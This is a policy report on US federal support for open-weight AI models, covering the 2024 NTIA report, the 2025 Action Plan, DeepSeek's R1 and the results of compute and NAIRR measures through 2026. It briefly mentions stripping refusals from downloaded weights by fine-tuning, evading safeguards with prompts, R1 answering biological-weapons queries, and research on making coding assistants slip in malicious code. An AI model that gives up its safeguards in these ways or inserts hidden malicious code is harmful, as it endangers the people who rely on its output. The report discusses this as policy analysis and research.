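# US federal support for open-weight AI models: the 2025 Action Plan and its results

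## Open-weight models and US policy before July 2025

Open-weight models are AI models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them. President Biden ordered a federal study of them in October 2023. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published a strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in which it asked federal agencies to support open-weight models. In the twenty-one months between, the Biden administration considered restricting published weights and decided against it for the time being. It also wrote export controls for unpublished weights, which the Trump administration refused to enforce. During the same period, a Chinese company published the weights of a model about as good as the best that American companies were selling.

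### What downloaded weights allow

A language model converts the words it receives into numbers, performs many multiplications and additions on them, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the predictions become good. A model can have hundreds of billions of weights. They are very expensive to produce but cheap to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the people who trained it.

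Many developers never release their models' weights. Their customers type into an app, or connect their own software to a paid interface (an API), and get back only the answers. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes what changes when a developer publishes the weights, starting with customisation. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change what it does, for instance on text in a language that the developer neglected. They can also shrink it to fit smaller machines, or merge it with another model, without any new data. All of this costs far less than training a model from scratch.

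The same freedom lets a hostile user fine-tune away a model's refusals and distribute the altered copy. Closed models are vulnerable too, because users bypass their safeguards with clever prompts and some companies sell fine-tuning through their interfaces. But the developer of a closed model can still monitor customers and cut off their access.

Someone who holds the weights can also run the model on a private or rented machine without sending data to the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. As a result, the developer cannot see misuse or take the model back. Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight developers post their files, can delete a model but not the copies people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator to shut down.

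A model's size limits this to some extent. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights and needs roughly 670 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, far more than an ordinary computer has. NTIA noted that users of large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, where legal tools such as takedown requests can be used.

Models described as "open" differ in how much their developers release. DeepSeek's R1 is open-weight. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the licence notice, but it did not release the training data. OLMo 2, from the Seattle nonprofit Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), is open-source in the full sense. Ai2 released the model under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, and also published the training data and code, so a laboratory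 with enough computing power could study how the model was made and rebuild it. OpenAI's o1 is closed. OpenAI does not license the weights to anyone outside the company, and its terms of service forbid customers, among other things, to use the model's answers to build competing models.

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under its own, narrower licence, which rules out military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites reports that Chinese users put Llama to military purposes anyway. It concludes that the technical availability of weights matters more for governance than what a licence permits. That seems right for misuse, but the licence still matters a great deal to a business deciding what to build on.

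OpenAI's ban on using its models' answers to build rivals is a ban on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation does not require the weights, so closed models can be distilled too, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek openly distilled its own model, R1, by fine-tuning smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers. It published the resulting models, the smallest of which runs on a laptop.

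### Order 14110 and the NTIA report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, their safety test results, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected.

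Pending a definition from the Commerce Department, Biden's reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold, so in practice the requirement applied to the next generation of models.

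A company that planned to publish its model's weights would have had to file the same reports as other companies under this duty, including one on how it was protecting those weights.

Section 4.6 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on AI models with published weights. The order listed the removal of safeguards among the risks of publishing weights, and innovation, including AI safety research, among the benefits. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report that July.

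The report based its reasoning on marginal risk, the danger that published weights add beyond what closed models and other existing technology already make possible. A model that only repeats textbook information adds little risk, even on a dangerous subject. NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It considered restricting weights, monitoring the field while keeping the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* favored monitoring and advised against restriction "at this time".

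Under NTIA's monitoring plan, the government would collect evidence through research, standards and, where appropriate, compulsory audits, then compare it with thresholds set in advance. If a threshold was crossed, the government could restrict access to models or take some milder measure. NTIA also wanted to measure the lag, the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. The plan depends on this lag because nobody can recall published weights. Monitoring helps only if a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, leaving time to act before an open one matches it. In 2024, Epoch AI put the lag at between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues.

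NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had already developed or released a model with the ability that warranted it. This is a fair objection to the plan, but the alternative was to restrict a whole class of models when NTIA had looked for evidence to justify doing so and could not find it. The plan also needed an administration willing to carry it out, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than six months after the report.

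### The export rule of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also contained what the law firm Steptoe describes as the first export controls on AI model weights.

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes export controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110. Sending these weights to a broad set of countries would require a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could send them without one, except to places under an arms embargo. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites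 the risks of non-experts gaining access to weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and mass surveillance.

Published weights were exempt, whatever the size of the model. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even above the 10^26 threshold, since it makes little sense to restrict a model weaker than one anyone can download. The capability level below which closed models were exempt would rise with every stronger open release, and nothing in the announcement limited this to American releases. Oddly, a company needed permission to send a large closed model's weights to many countries but could post the same weights online without permission.

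Commerce never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, it announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The rule nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations and remained legally in force, though many accounts treat it as having ended on 13 May. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had taken none of the formal steps needed to repeal the rule. Commerce told the auditors that the announcement had only begun the process.

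The formal repeal came with a new chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, lists the control on model weights among the provisions removed.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, with weights free to download, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, only months earlier. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a set of hard school-competition mathematics problems, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7%. A week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, and Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry.

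R1 weakened the case for restricting open weights, which had rested partly on keeping American models from Chinese rivals. A Chinese company now had a comparable model and was giving it away. R1 also made the federal thresholds look badly placed. Epoch AI estimates that training R1's base model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the level at which Biden's reporting duty and export controls began.

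Adoption was also a concern, because developers build on models that are good and free. If those models are Chinese, the tools and habits that develop around them will be Chinese too. The libertarian think tank Cato published a comment on the export rule that took the "DeepSeek moment" as proof that American leadership was far from assured. The comment also argued that the worldwide spread of American models was itself a resource, because it gives developers the usage data they need for research.

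Not everyone in Washington drew that lesson. Nine days after R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off all trade in AI technology with China. Federal policy had already tolerated open weights before R1, pending evidence of harm. NTIA had declined to restrict them, and Biden's export rule had spared them. R1 added a reason to promote American open models as a way to compete with China. By July 2025, Özcan and colleagues could cite a public statement by the senior White House adviser on AI as a sign of growing support for American leadership in open-weight development.

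### Order 14179 and the public comments

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025. It directed his advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to produce an action plan within 180 days. The order does not mention open weights, but it has remained the base of the administration's AI policy. Trump cited it in the opening lines of his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

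In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the Action Plan should contain, and listed open-source development among the possible topics. It received more than 10,000 comments by mid-March.

OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In its submission it called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" and wrote that the country needed both. This was a very small request, and OpenAI seems to have been keeping its options open while it pressed for other things, including relief from state AI laws. OpenAI repeated the "false choice" line in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) when it released its gpt-oss models that August.

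Organisations that depend on open release wanted more federal support. Hugging Face urged the administration to recognise open source and open science as fundamental to American success in AI, and to favour efficient models and transparent systems. Ai2 urged it to support a fully open American AI ecosystem.

Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, submitted the wariest of the prominent comments. It reported that R1 had answered most of the company's test questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious purpose was plain. It asked the government to build the capacity to test powerful models quickly, whether foreign or domestic, including those released on the open internet, but it did not ask for a ban on publishing weights.

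## What the Action Plan says about open models

President Trump launched the Action Plan on 23 July 2025 at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has thirty headings under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The section under the third heading, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", is about a page long.

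Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. Dean Ball said on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal website, that his job at OSTP had largely been to lead the drafting. He had already taken a position on open models in a November 2024 article with Keegan McBride, "The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race", which is listed on Just Security's *Dean W. Ball* page.

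### The passage, statement by statement

The White House begins by treating open-source and open-weight models together, then names three groups that benefit from them.

Startups can adapt an open model without depending on a company that sells a closed one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who co-wrote Ai2's comment to the White House, agreed in *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, a commentary he published on Interconnects the day the plan was released. He added that startups were mostly using Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, while larger companies hesitated to adopt Chinese models.

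The White House says businesses and governments often hold sensitive data that they cannot send to the seller of a closed model. That is too strong for much of the government's own work, since the plan also calls for agencies to give frontier language models to every employee who could benefit, and the leading ones were closed. The claim fits health care better, and Lambert saw open models slowly spreading there.

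Academic researchers often need a model's training data as well as its weights to run rigorous experiments. Most open-weight models come without that data, so this argument really supports fully open-source models such as OLMo 2. The White House proposed nothing to make AI companies publish their data. The closest measure, under another heading, would require federally funded researchers to disclose the non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their experiments. Lambert worried that academics would have plenty of computing power but no fully open model good enough to be worth studying. To prevent that, he gave himself about 18 months to finish what he called the American DeepSeek Project.

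The Action Plan says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in academic research and some areas of business. It therefore calls for the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values".

Finally, the White House leaves the decision on whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and makes the government responsible for creating a supportive environment. It is less clear whether the plan protects companies from a future ban. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers recalled that NTIA had refused in 2024 to rule out restrictions permanently. He thought the plan arguably left that position in place.

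Lambert thought the same sentence showed why America had so few strong open models. He argued that releasing them brings a company little business value, so a government that doesn't intervene will get good ones only if the leading laboratories happen to want to publish. Otherwise, somebody has to invest in organisations whose business interests don't conflict with releasing models.

### The five recommended actions

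The White House followed this with five recommendations. They involve OSTP, NTIA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which was then a pilot programme and gives researchers computing power, models and data.

| Recommended action | Agency named |
| --- | --- |
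| Improve the financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy large amounts without long contracts | NIST, OSTP and NSF's NAIRR pilot, working with industry; no single lead |
| Partner with technology companies to give researchers more private-sector computing, models, data and software | No lead; the work falls under the NAIRR pilot |
| Build a "lean and sustainable" operation to run NAIRR and connect more researchers and educators to it | No lead |
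| Publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal research spending | OSTP |
| Bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models | NTIA, for the Commerce Department |

Only NTIA's task is specifically about open models. The measures on computing power and NAIRR would help a startup that keeps its weights secret as much as one that publishes them, and the research plan covers federal AI research of every kind. None of the five measures pays anyone to train or release an open model. Lambert supported NAIRR but noted that it gives many people small amounts of computing power, which is not enough to train a large model.

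The plan also doesn't use the government's own purchasing to support open models, as FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) pointed out. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had suggested two years earlier that federal buying rules could give open-source technology the market it lacked. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies thought the plan was the wrong place to be that prescriptive, because proprietary software is often the right choice. The White House did, however, tell agencies in the plan to contract only with developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias".

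### Testing the geostrategic argument

The White House argued in two sentences that open models have geostrategic value. Spelled out, the argument is that people adopt models that are free and good, and build products, tools and research methods around them. The models become standards, and countries that rely on those standards come to depend on whoever supplies them. In the plan's introduction, the White House predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically and militarily, and it wants allies to build on American technology.

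The evidence for adoption is good, although in July 2025 it favoured China. Kevin Xu, in Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* (a different newsletter from Lambert's), cited rankings from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which the four best open models all came from Chinese laboratories. Withers judged that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in capability and use. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, described them as already the foundation of much academic research and commercial use in China and many other countries.

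It is harder to show that an open model can become a standard that users stay with. Singapore's national AI programme builds SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (November 2025) reported that the programme had based its latest version on a Qwen model instead of one of Meta's. Alibaba helped train it on a further 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) of Southeast Asian text, while the programme contributed regional data and evaluated the model. A team that keeps its own data can repeat its fine-tuning on a different model.

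The programme has not settled on Alibaba either. *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as foundations, and GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* counts variants built on four open models. The case is awkward for Washington because a Chinese model displaced an American one four months after the Action Plan, as the White House had feared, but the ease of the switch suggests that the programme had never depended much on the American model.

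The argument is weakest on dependence, because nobody can take back published weights. Closed models do create dependence. According to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026), the administration directed Anthropic in mid-2026 to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its newest models. If the weights had been open, it could not have cut off foreigners who had already downloaded them. This is a large part of why open models appeal to governments worried about their sovereignty, and it removes most of the supplier's potential leverage.

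The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that most of AI's economic and strategic value goes to those who adapt and use models. If so, a country that builds on someone else's open model keeps most of the benefit at home. Chatham House saw a similar opportunity for Britain to build its own industry on American open models without upsetting its closest ally. A supplier keeps some influence because users who want a better model depend on its next release, though they can switch to a competitor's.

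Publishing a model also helps rivals. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried about China benefiting from American openness, and mentioned earlier reports of Chinese military applications built on Llama. This drawback was modest in July 2025, because Chinese developers already had better open models. It would grow if the policy worked, since rivals can learn more from a leading American model than from one that trails theirs.

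Supporters reply that restricting open models would not stop rivals. *AI Leadership Isn't Won by Hiding the Ball*, from the conservative policy institute American Action Forum, cites DeepSeek as proof that countries can advance by building on models developed elsewhere, and concludes that America does better by making its own technology the most attractive to build on. Microsoft (2026) published a letter in August with a similar warning that premature restrictions on open models could drive innovation overseas.

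The argument for American open models is therefore stronger as a defensive one. Good American open models probably give Washington little control over the people who use them, but they give those people a reason not to build on Chinese models, which is useful even if nobody comes to depend on the American ones.

### What the plan does not provide

*Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 103 recommended actions in the plan and described them as advisory. About a third have no lead agency, and none has a timetable. The White House did not make clear whether the plan would bring new funding, which only Congress can appropriate. Trump signed three executive orders to accompany the plan, on data centre permits, exports and "woke AI" in government, but none on open models.

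In a collection of expert comments for the Atlantic Council, Brookie, Herr and colleagues asked whether enough expertise and funding would survive the administration's budget and staff cuts, including those at NSF. Lambert was less worried about this because AI was one of the few areas that NSF's proposed 2026 budget spared. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported the plan but warned that a future administration could easily undo much of it unless Congress acted.

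The White House also did not define "American values". The closest guidance is in the plan's section on free speech, which asks that models sold to the government be objective. It also asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Withers said that ideological bias can be subjective, and that a model may pick up leanings from its training data without its developer choosing them.

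Even if the values were defined, users could change them in a published model by fine-tuning it. Michael Depp, another CNAS researcher, wanted the government to support people who fine-tune the censorship out of Chinese models and release the results. A foreign government could likewise fine-tune censorship into an American model.

### The passages about protection

Other parts of the plan aim to keep AI technology away from adversaries. The copy in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, recommends that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help leading American developers protect their work from hackers and insiders (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Janet Egan of CNAS said model weights are an obvious target because training costs keep rising and theft is cheaper. She thought companies lacked the threat intelligence to defend themselves against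 foreign states, and that the government might eventually have to make security compulsory.

The White House asked for new technical standards to help military and intelligence data centres resist the most capable state attackers. It also wanted CAISI to work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It reasoned that because America leads in AI, the dangers of its best models show what adversaries will soon have. If a company publishes the weights of such a model, adversaries have it the same day, so there is no advance warning.

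The White House did not tie these tests to release decisions. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* (2025) noted that companies still did not have to evaluate their models. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) added that nobody had settled what should happen when a test finds that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. NTIA's 2024 monitoring plan had at least called for setting thresholds in advance.

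The plan's third pillar opens by calling for the US to build a global alliance on American AI while preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Downloading a published American model is legal, and it is a fairly literal form of free-riding.

A company can satisfy both sets of passages by publishing some models and guarding its best, as OpenAI did in August 2025. Esteban Ponce de León, an Atlantic Council commentator, expected firms to compete this way, choosing what to keep proprietary and what to release in order to shape global standards. Michael Horowitz of CFR, who saw "two impulses" in the plan, put support for open models and the testing of frontier models on the same side. That seems right, since a government that tests models can tolerate more openness than one that knows nothing about them. But the White House gave no rule for deciding which models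 are too dangerous to publish. Forecasts in which governments lock up the weights of advanced AI resemble the other set of passages more than the page on open models.

### Models in the export programme

One of the orders that Trump signed on 23 July, Executive Order 14320, put the plan's export recommendation into effect. The Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) gives its terms. The Commerce Department had 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program and was to invite proposals from groups of companies. Each group had to offer a "full-stack" package made up of:

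- computer hardware, data storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for supplying and labelling data
- AI models and systems
- security measures for those models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

The companies also had to name their target countries, explain who would build, own and run the data centres, list the federal help they wanted, and comply with export controls. Commerce would choose the winners after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and OSTP. Winning packages would get priority for loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and technical assistance, if Congress provided the funds.

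Models are one of several components in this order, and Trump did not distinguish between open and closed ones. A country that buys its chips, cloud services and maintenance from American companies cannot easily replace them, so the package could create a dependence that a free download does not. Xu compared the idea to Huawei's "AI in a box", which combines the company's hardware with leading Chinese models. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS traced it to the spread of 4G and 5G networks, where Huawei often won by bundling equipment with finance and support. The American package could include an American open model, which the buyer could keep if relations soured. But a company that wants steady income from the deal has more reason to offer a closed one.

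Trisha Ray, also at the Atlantic Council, saw US export controls as an obstacle because they limit what American companies can put into such packages. Chatham House judged that the packages would tie partners to American suppliers, much as Microsoft Office had, and doubted that large markets would be comfortable with this.

### First reactions

Reactions to the open-model passage were mostly favourable, even among some people who disliked the rest of the plan. Stanford HAI called it the strongest federal endorsement of open models to date. Daniel Castro, a technology-policy analyst, told FedScoop that the administration had made the "right call", because open models lower the cost of entry for American developers and spread American tools abroad. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) collected statements from advocacy groups and industry. Samir Jain of the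 Center for Democracy and Technology called the plan overall a missed opportunity but counted its promotion of open models among the positives.

A panel at the American Enterprise Institute saw the passage as a significant shift away from Biden-era caution, according to AEI's *A Deep Dive into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. The tone did change, but the substance changed less, because NTIA had already advised against restrictions.

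Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge criticized the plan as severely lacking on training data, computing power and research talent, which he called the real constraints on AI innovation. Lambert and *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), both noted that the White House had left out immigration, which many of the public comments had stressed.

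Anthropic had been wary of open releases in its submission that spring, but its response to the plan, published the same day as the plan, did not mention open models. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the support for NAIRR and for CAISI's testing of frontier models, asked for more transparency from developers, and objected to the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

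## Compute, research and business adoption: the five measures and their results

By December 2026, the one clear success among the White House's five recommendations on open models was the expansion of NAIRR, the programme that shares computing power, models and data with researchers. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, audited all 103 of the plan's recommendations in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), counting only progress it could verify in public. It found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven, had partly carried out 54 and had work under way on nine. It could not verify progress on the other 33.

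The auditors thought agencies did best on recommendations they could meet by publishing a document or opening a programme, and worst on those that depended on construction, money from Congress or the agreement of companies. The open-model measures showed the opposite pattern. The two that needed only a document and some meetings seem not to have happened, while NAIRR, which relies on 13 agencies and 28 private contributors, did best.

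### A financial market for compute

AI developers rent much of their computing power by the hour as GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that a startup or laboratory wanting 1,000 GPUs often has to commit for two or three years to get a low price, and that renting on demand usually costs more. The White House's remedy was to develop spot and forward markets for computing power, like those for commodities. Buyers in a spot market pay the current price for immediate delivery, while buyers and sellers in a forward market agree now on the price and quantity for later delivery.

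A startup that needed 1,000 GPUs for 90 days to train a model would use 2.16 million GPU-hours (1,000 × 90 × 24). The prices in this table are illustrative.

| How the startup gets the GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours paid for | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On demand | $3.50 | 2.16 million | $7.56 million |
| Forward contract for the 90 days | $2.50 | 2.16 million | $5.4 million |
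| Three-year contract | $2.00 | 26.28 million | $52.6 million |

The three-year contract has the lowest hourly price but by far the highest bill, because the startup pays for 24 million GPU-hours it doesn't need. The forward contract saves the startup $2.16 million compared with renting on demand and lets it settle its budget months ahead. The cloud company might accept the lower price because selling the time in advance means it doesn't risk leaving the chips idle.

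A resale market would instead let the startup sign the three-year contract and sell the hours it didn't use. At $1.50 an hour, it would recover $36.2 million, and its 90 days of training would have cost $16.4 million, about three times the forward price. To match the forward price, it would have to resell at about $1.96 an hour, almost the full price it paid. That is unlikely because the chips lose value whenever Nvidia releases a better one, and few startups could sign a $52.6 million contract anyway. Resale would help startups mostly as buyers, since larger companies could sell them spare capacity for short periods.

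Compute is harder to trade than oil. Barrels of the same grade are interchangeable, but the value of a GPU-hour depends on the chip, the network around it and the data centre's location. A startup training one large model needs its 1,000 GPUs close together on a fast network, so it can't buy 100 from each of ten sellers. Unused GPU-hours also can't be stored. Electricity has working spot and forward markets even though it is expensive to store, but one kilowatt-hour is much like another and electricity traders share a grid.

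Prices are also hard to see. Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking company Silicon Data, said they can vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract (CME Group, 2026). When CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, set a launch date in August 2026, she added that buyers could pay very different amounts for identical capacity without knowing who had the better deal.

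CME and Silicon Data planned to launch futures on GPU rental prices on 5 October 2026. Futures are standardised, exchange-traded contracts that fix a price for a later date. One set would track Silicon Data's index of hourly rents for Nvidia's H100 chip, and another would track its index for the newer B200. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the contracts would give AI compute its first public reference price.

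Each contract represents a month's rent for one GPU, so the startup in the example would buy about 3,000 of them to cover 1,000 H100s for three months. If it bought them at $2.50 an hour and the rental price then rose to $3.50, it would pay $7.56 million for the GPUs but gain $2.16 million on the futures, for a net cost of $5.4 million. If rents fell instead, its losses on the futures would cancel the saving. The futures follow an index, so they would protect the startup against a general rise in rents, but not fully if its own supplier charged more than the index. They also would not get it any GPUs. Cloud companies and large AI developers would probably use them much more than university laboratories.

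Campbell, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that CME would not have approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in time for its early October launch. The White House's recommendation on compute named NIST, OSTP and the NAIRR pilot, none of which regulates financial markets, and did not mention the commission. NIST might have helped by defining a standard unit of compute, which would make prices easier to compare, but the Wilson Center's auditors mention no work of that kind.

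The Wilson Center found that the federal government had not created a spot or forward market by late August. That test is slightly harsher than the White House's, because the plan asked agencies only to work with industry to speed up a market's growth. But the Wilson Center's only examples of progress came from private companies.

The largest came from Nvidia, which on 10 August 2026 announced memoranda of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The companies want to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, but Nvidia disclosed neither a timetable nor any firm's share (Babu and Binnie, *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion*). The memoranda are non-binding, and the financial firms will assess each deal separately (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI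 Expansion*).

Goldman Sachs's chief executive called this a chance to "create a market for credit backed by NVIDIA compute" (quoted by Raj in *Nvidia partners with 6 financial firms to mobilise $500 bn*). If a borrower defaults, the lender can move the GPUs to another customer, so they are reasonable security for a large loan. These loans help companies that want to build data centres, but do little directly for a laboratory that needs 1,000 GPUs for three months, though more data centres should eventually mean more chips to rent.

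The 2025 budget law, enacted before the plan came out, lets companies treat the cost of training AI as a research expense for tax purposes. Lambert had pointed to this measure, and he thought it mostly helped big companies.

### NAIRR

NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, eighteen months before the Action Plan. Agencies and companies contribute time on supercomputers, cloud credits, datasets, software and access to models. Researchers apply by describing their projects, and successful applicants get a share of a particular resource, not cash, for a limited time.

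By 2026 the programme had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across every state, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. These totals include the eighteen months before the plan and don't show how much computing power each team received.

NSF's examples of NAIRR projects include a model that identifies pests and plant diseases, which the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture trained on more than 134 million images with text descriptions. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code into output that still looked normal. A Cornell team used a small starter allocation to build KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI systems try to untie ropes. The systems managed simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex.

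The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University, depends directly on open models. It lets researchers examine what happens inside a large language model as it processes text, which people outside the company that developed the model can do only if its weights are published. NAIRR provides the computing time, but others have to provide models worth studying.

The White House had also asked for a "lean and sustainable" operation for NAIRR. In the second half of 2025 NSF invited organisations to compete to run a NAIRR Operations Center, which would take over from the pilot's temporary arrangements. In its two-year account, NSF describes a move from a pilot to a "sustained national capability" but does not name an operator or give a budget. NSF also mentions early talks about state or regional hubs that would combine computing with hands-on training. Nvidia later announced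 it was joining NSF's State and Regional AI Hubs programme, which builds on the pilot, and named the University of Florida as the model. A scheme begun there in 2020 now offers AI computing to all of the state's public universities.

NAIRR's obvious weakness is funding. The federal task force that designed it estimated in 2023 that the full programme would need $2.6 billion over six years. In November 2024, when NAIRR's funding needed action by Congress, Lambert wrote about how to save it. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut NSF as a whole by more than half, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026). Congress decides the budget and may refuse, and the administration spared AI when it proposed cuts to NSF the year before. Still, NSF is in a poor position to promise researchers a permanent service when it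 might lose half its money.

### Nvidia's billion dollars and the Genesis Mission

Most of the new money for research computing went to the Genesis Mission rather than NAIRR. President Trump created the mission by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, and the Energy Department leads much of the work. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion for it. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a shared platform, built by the Energy Department, that connects researchers with data, computing power and AI tools, much as NAIRR does.

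The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners that July, including computing credits, access to models and some direct funding. In October the White House published pledges worth $2.4 billion from 11 companies. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* lists them, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The companies pledged credits and tools, not cash, and the White House did not explain how they had calculated the values or over what period they would deliver them. It is unclear whether the October total includes July's commitments.

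Nvidia (2026) committed $1 billion over five years to support universities, invest in quantum computing, and help cloud companies that serve government agencies. Press reports have treated the pledge more narrowly, as money for federal research computing. Nvidia has not published a breakdown, as Lilly (2026) noted in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*. Lilly also observed that the pledge would lead the next generation of American scientists to build mostly on Nvidia's hardware and software.

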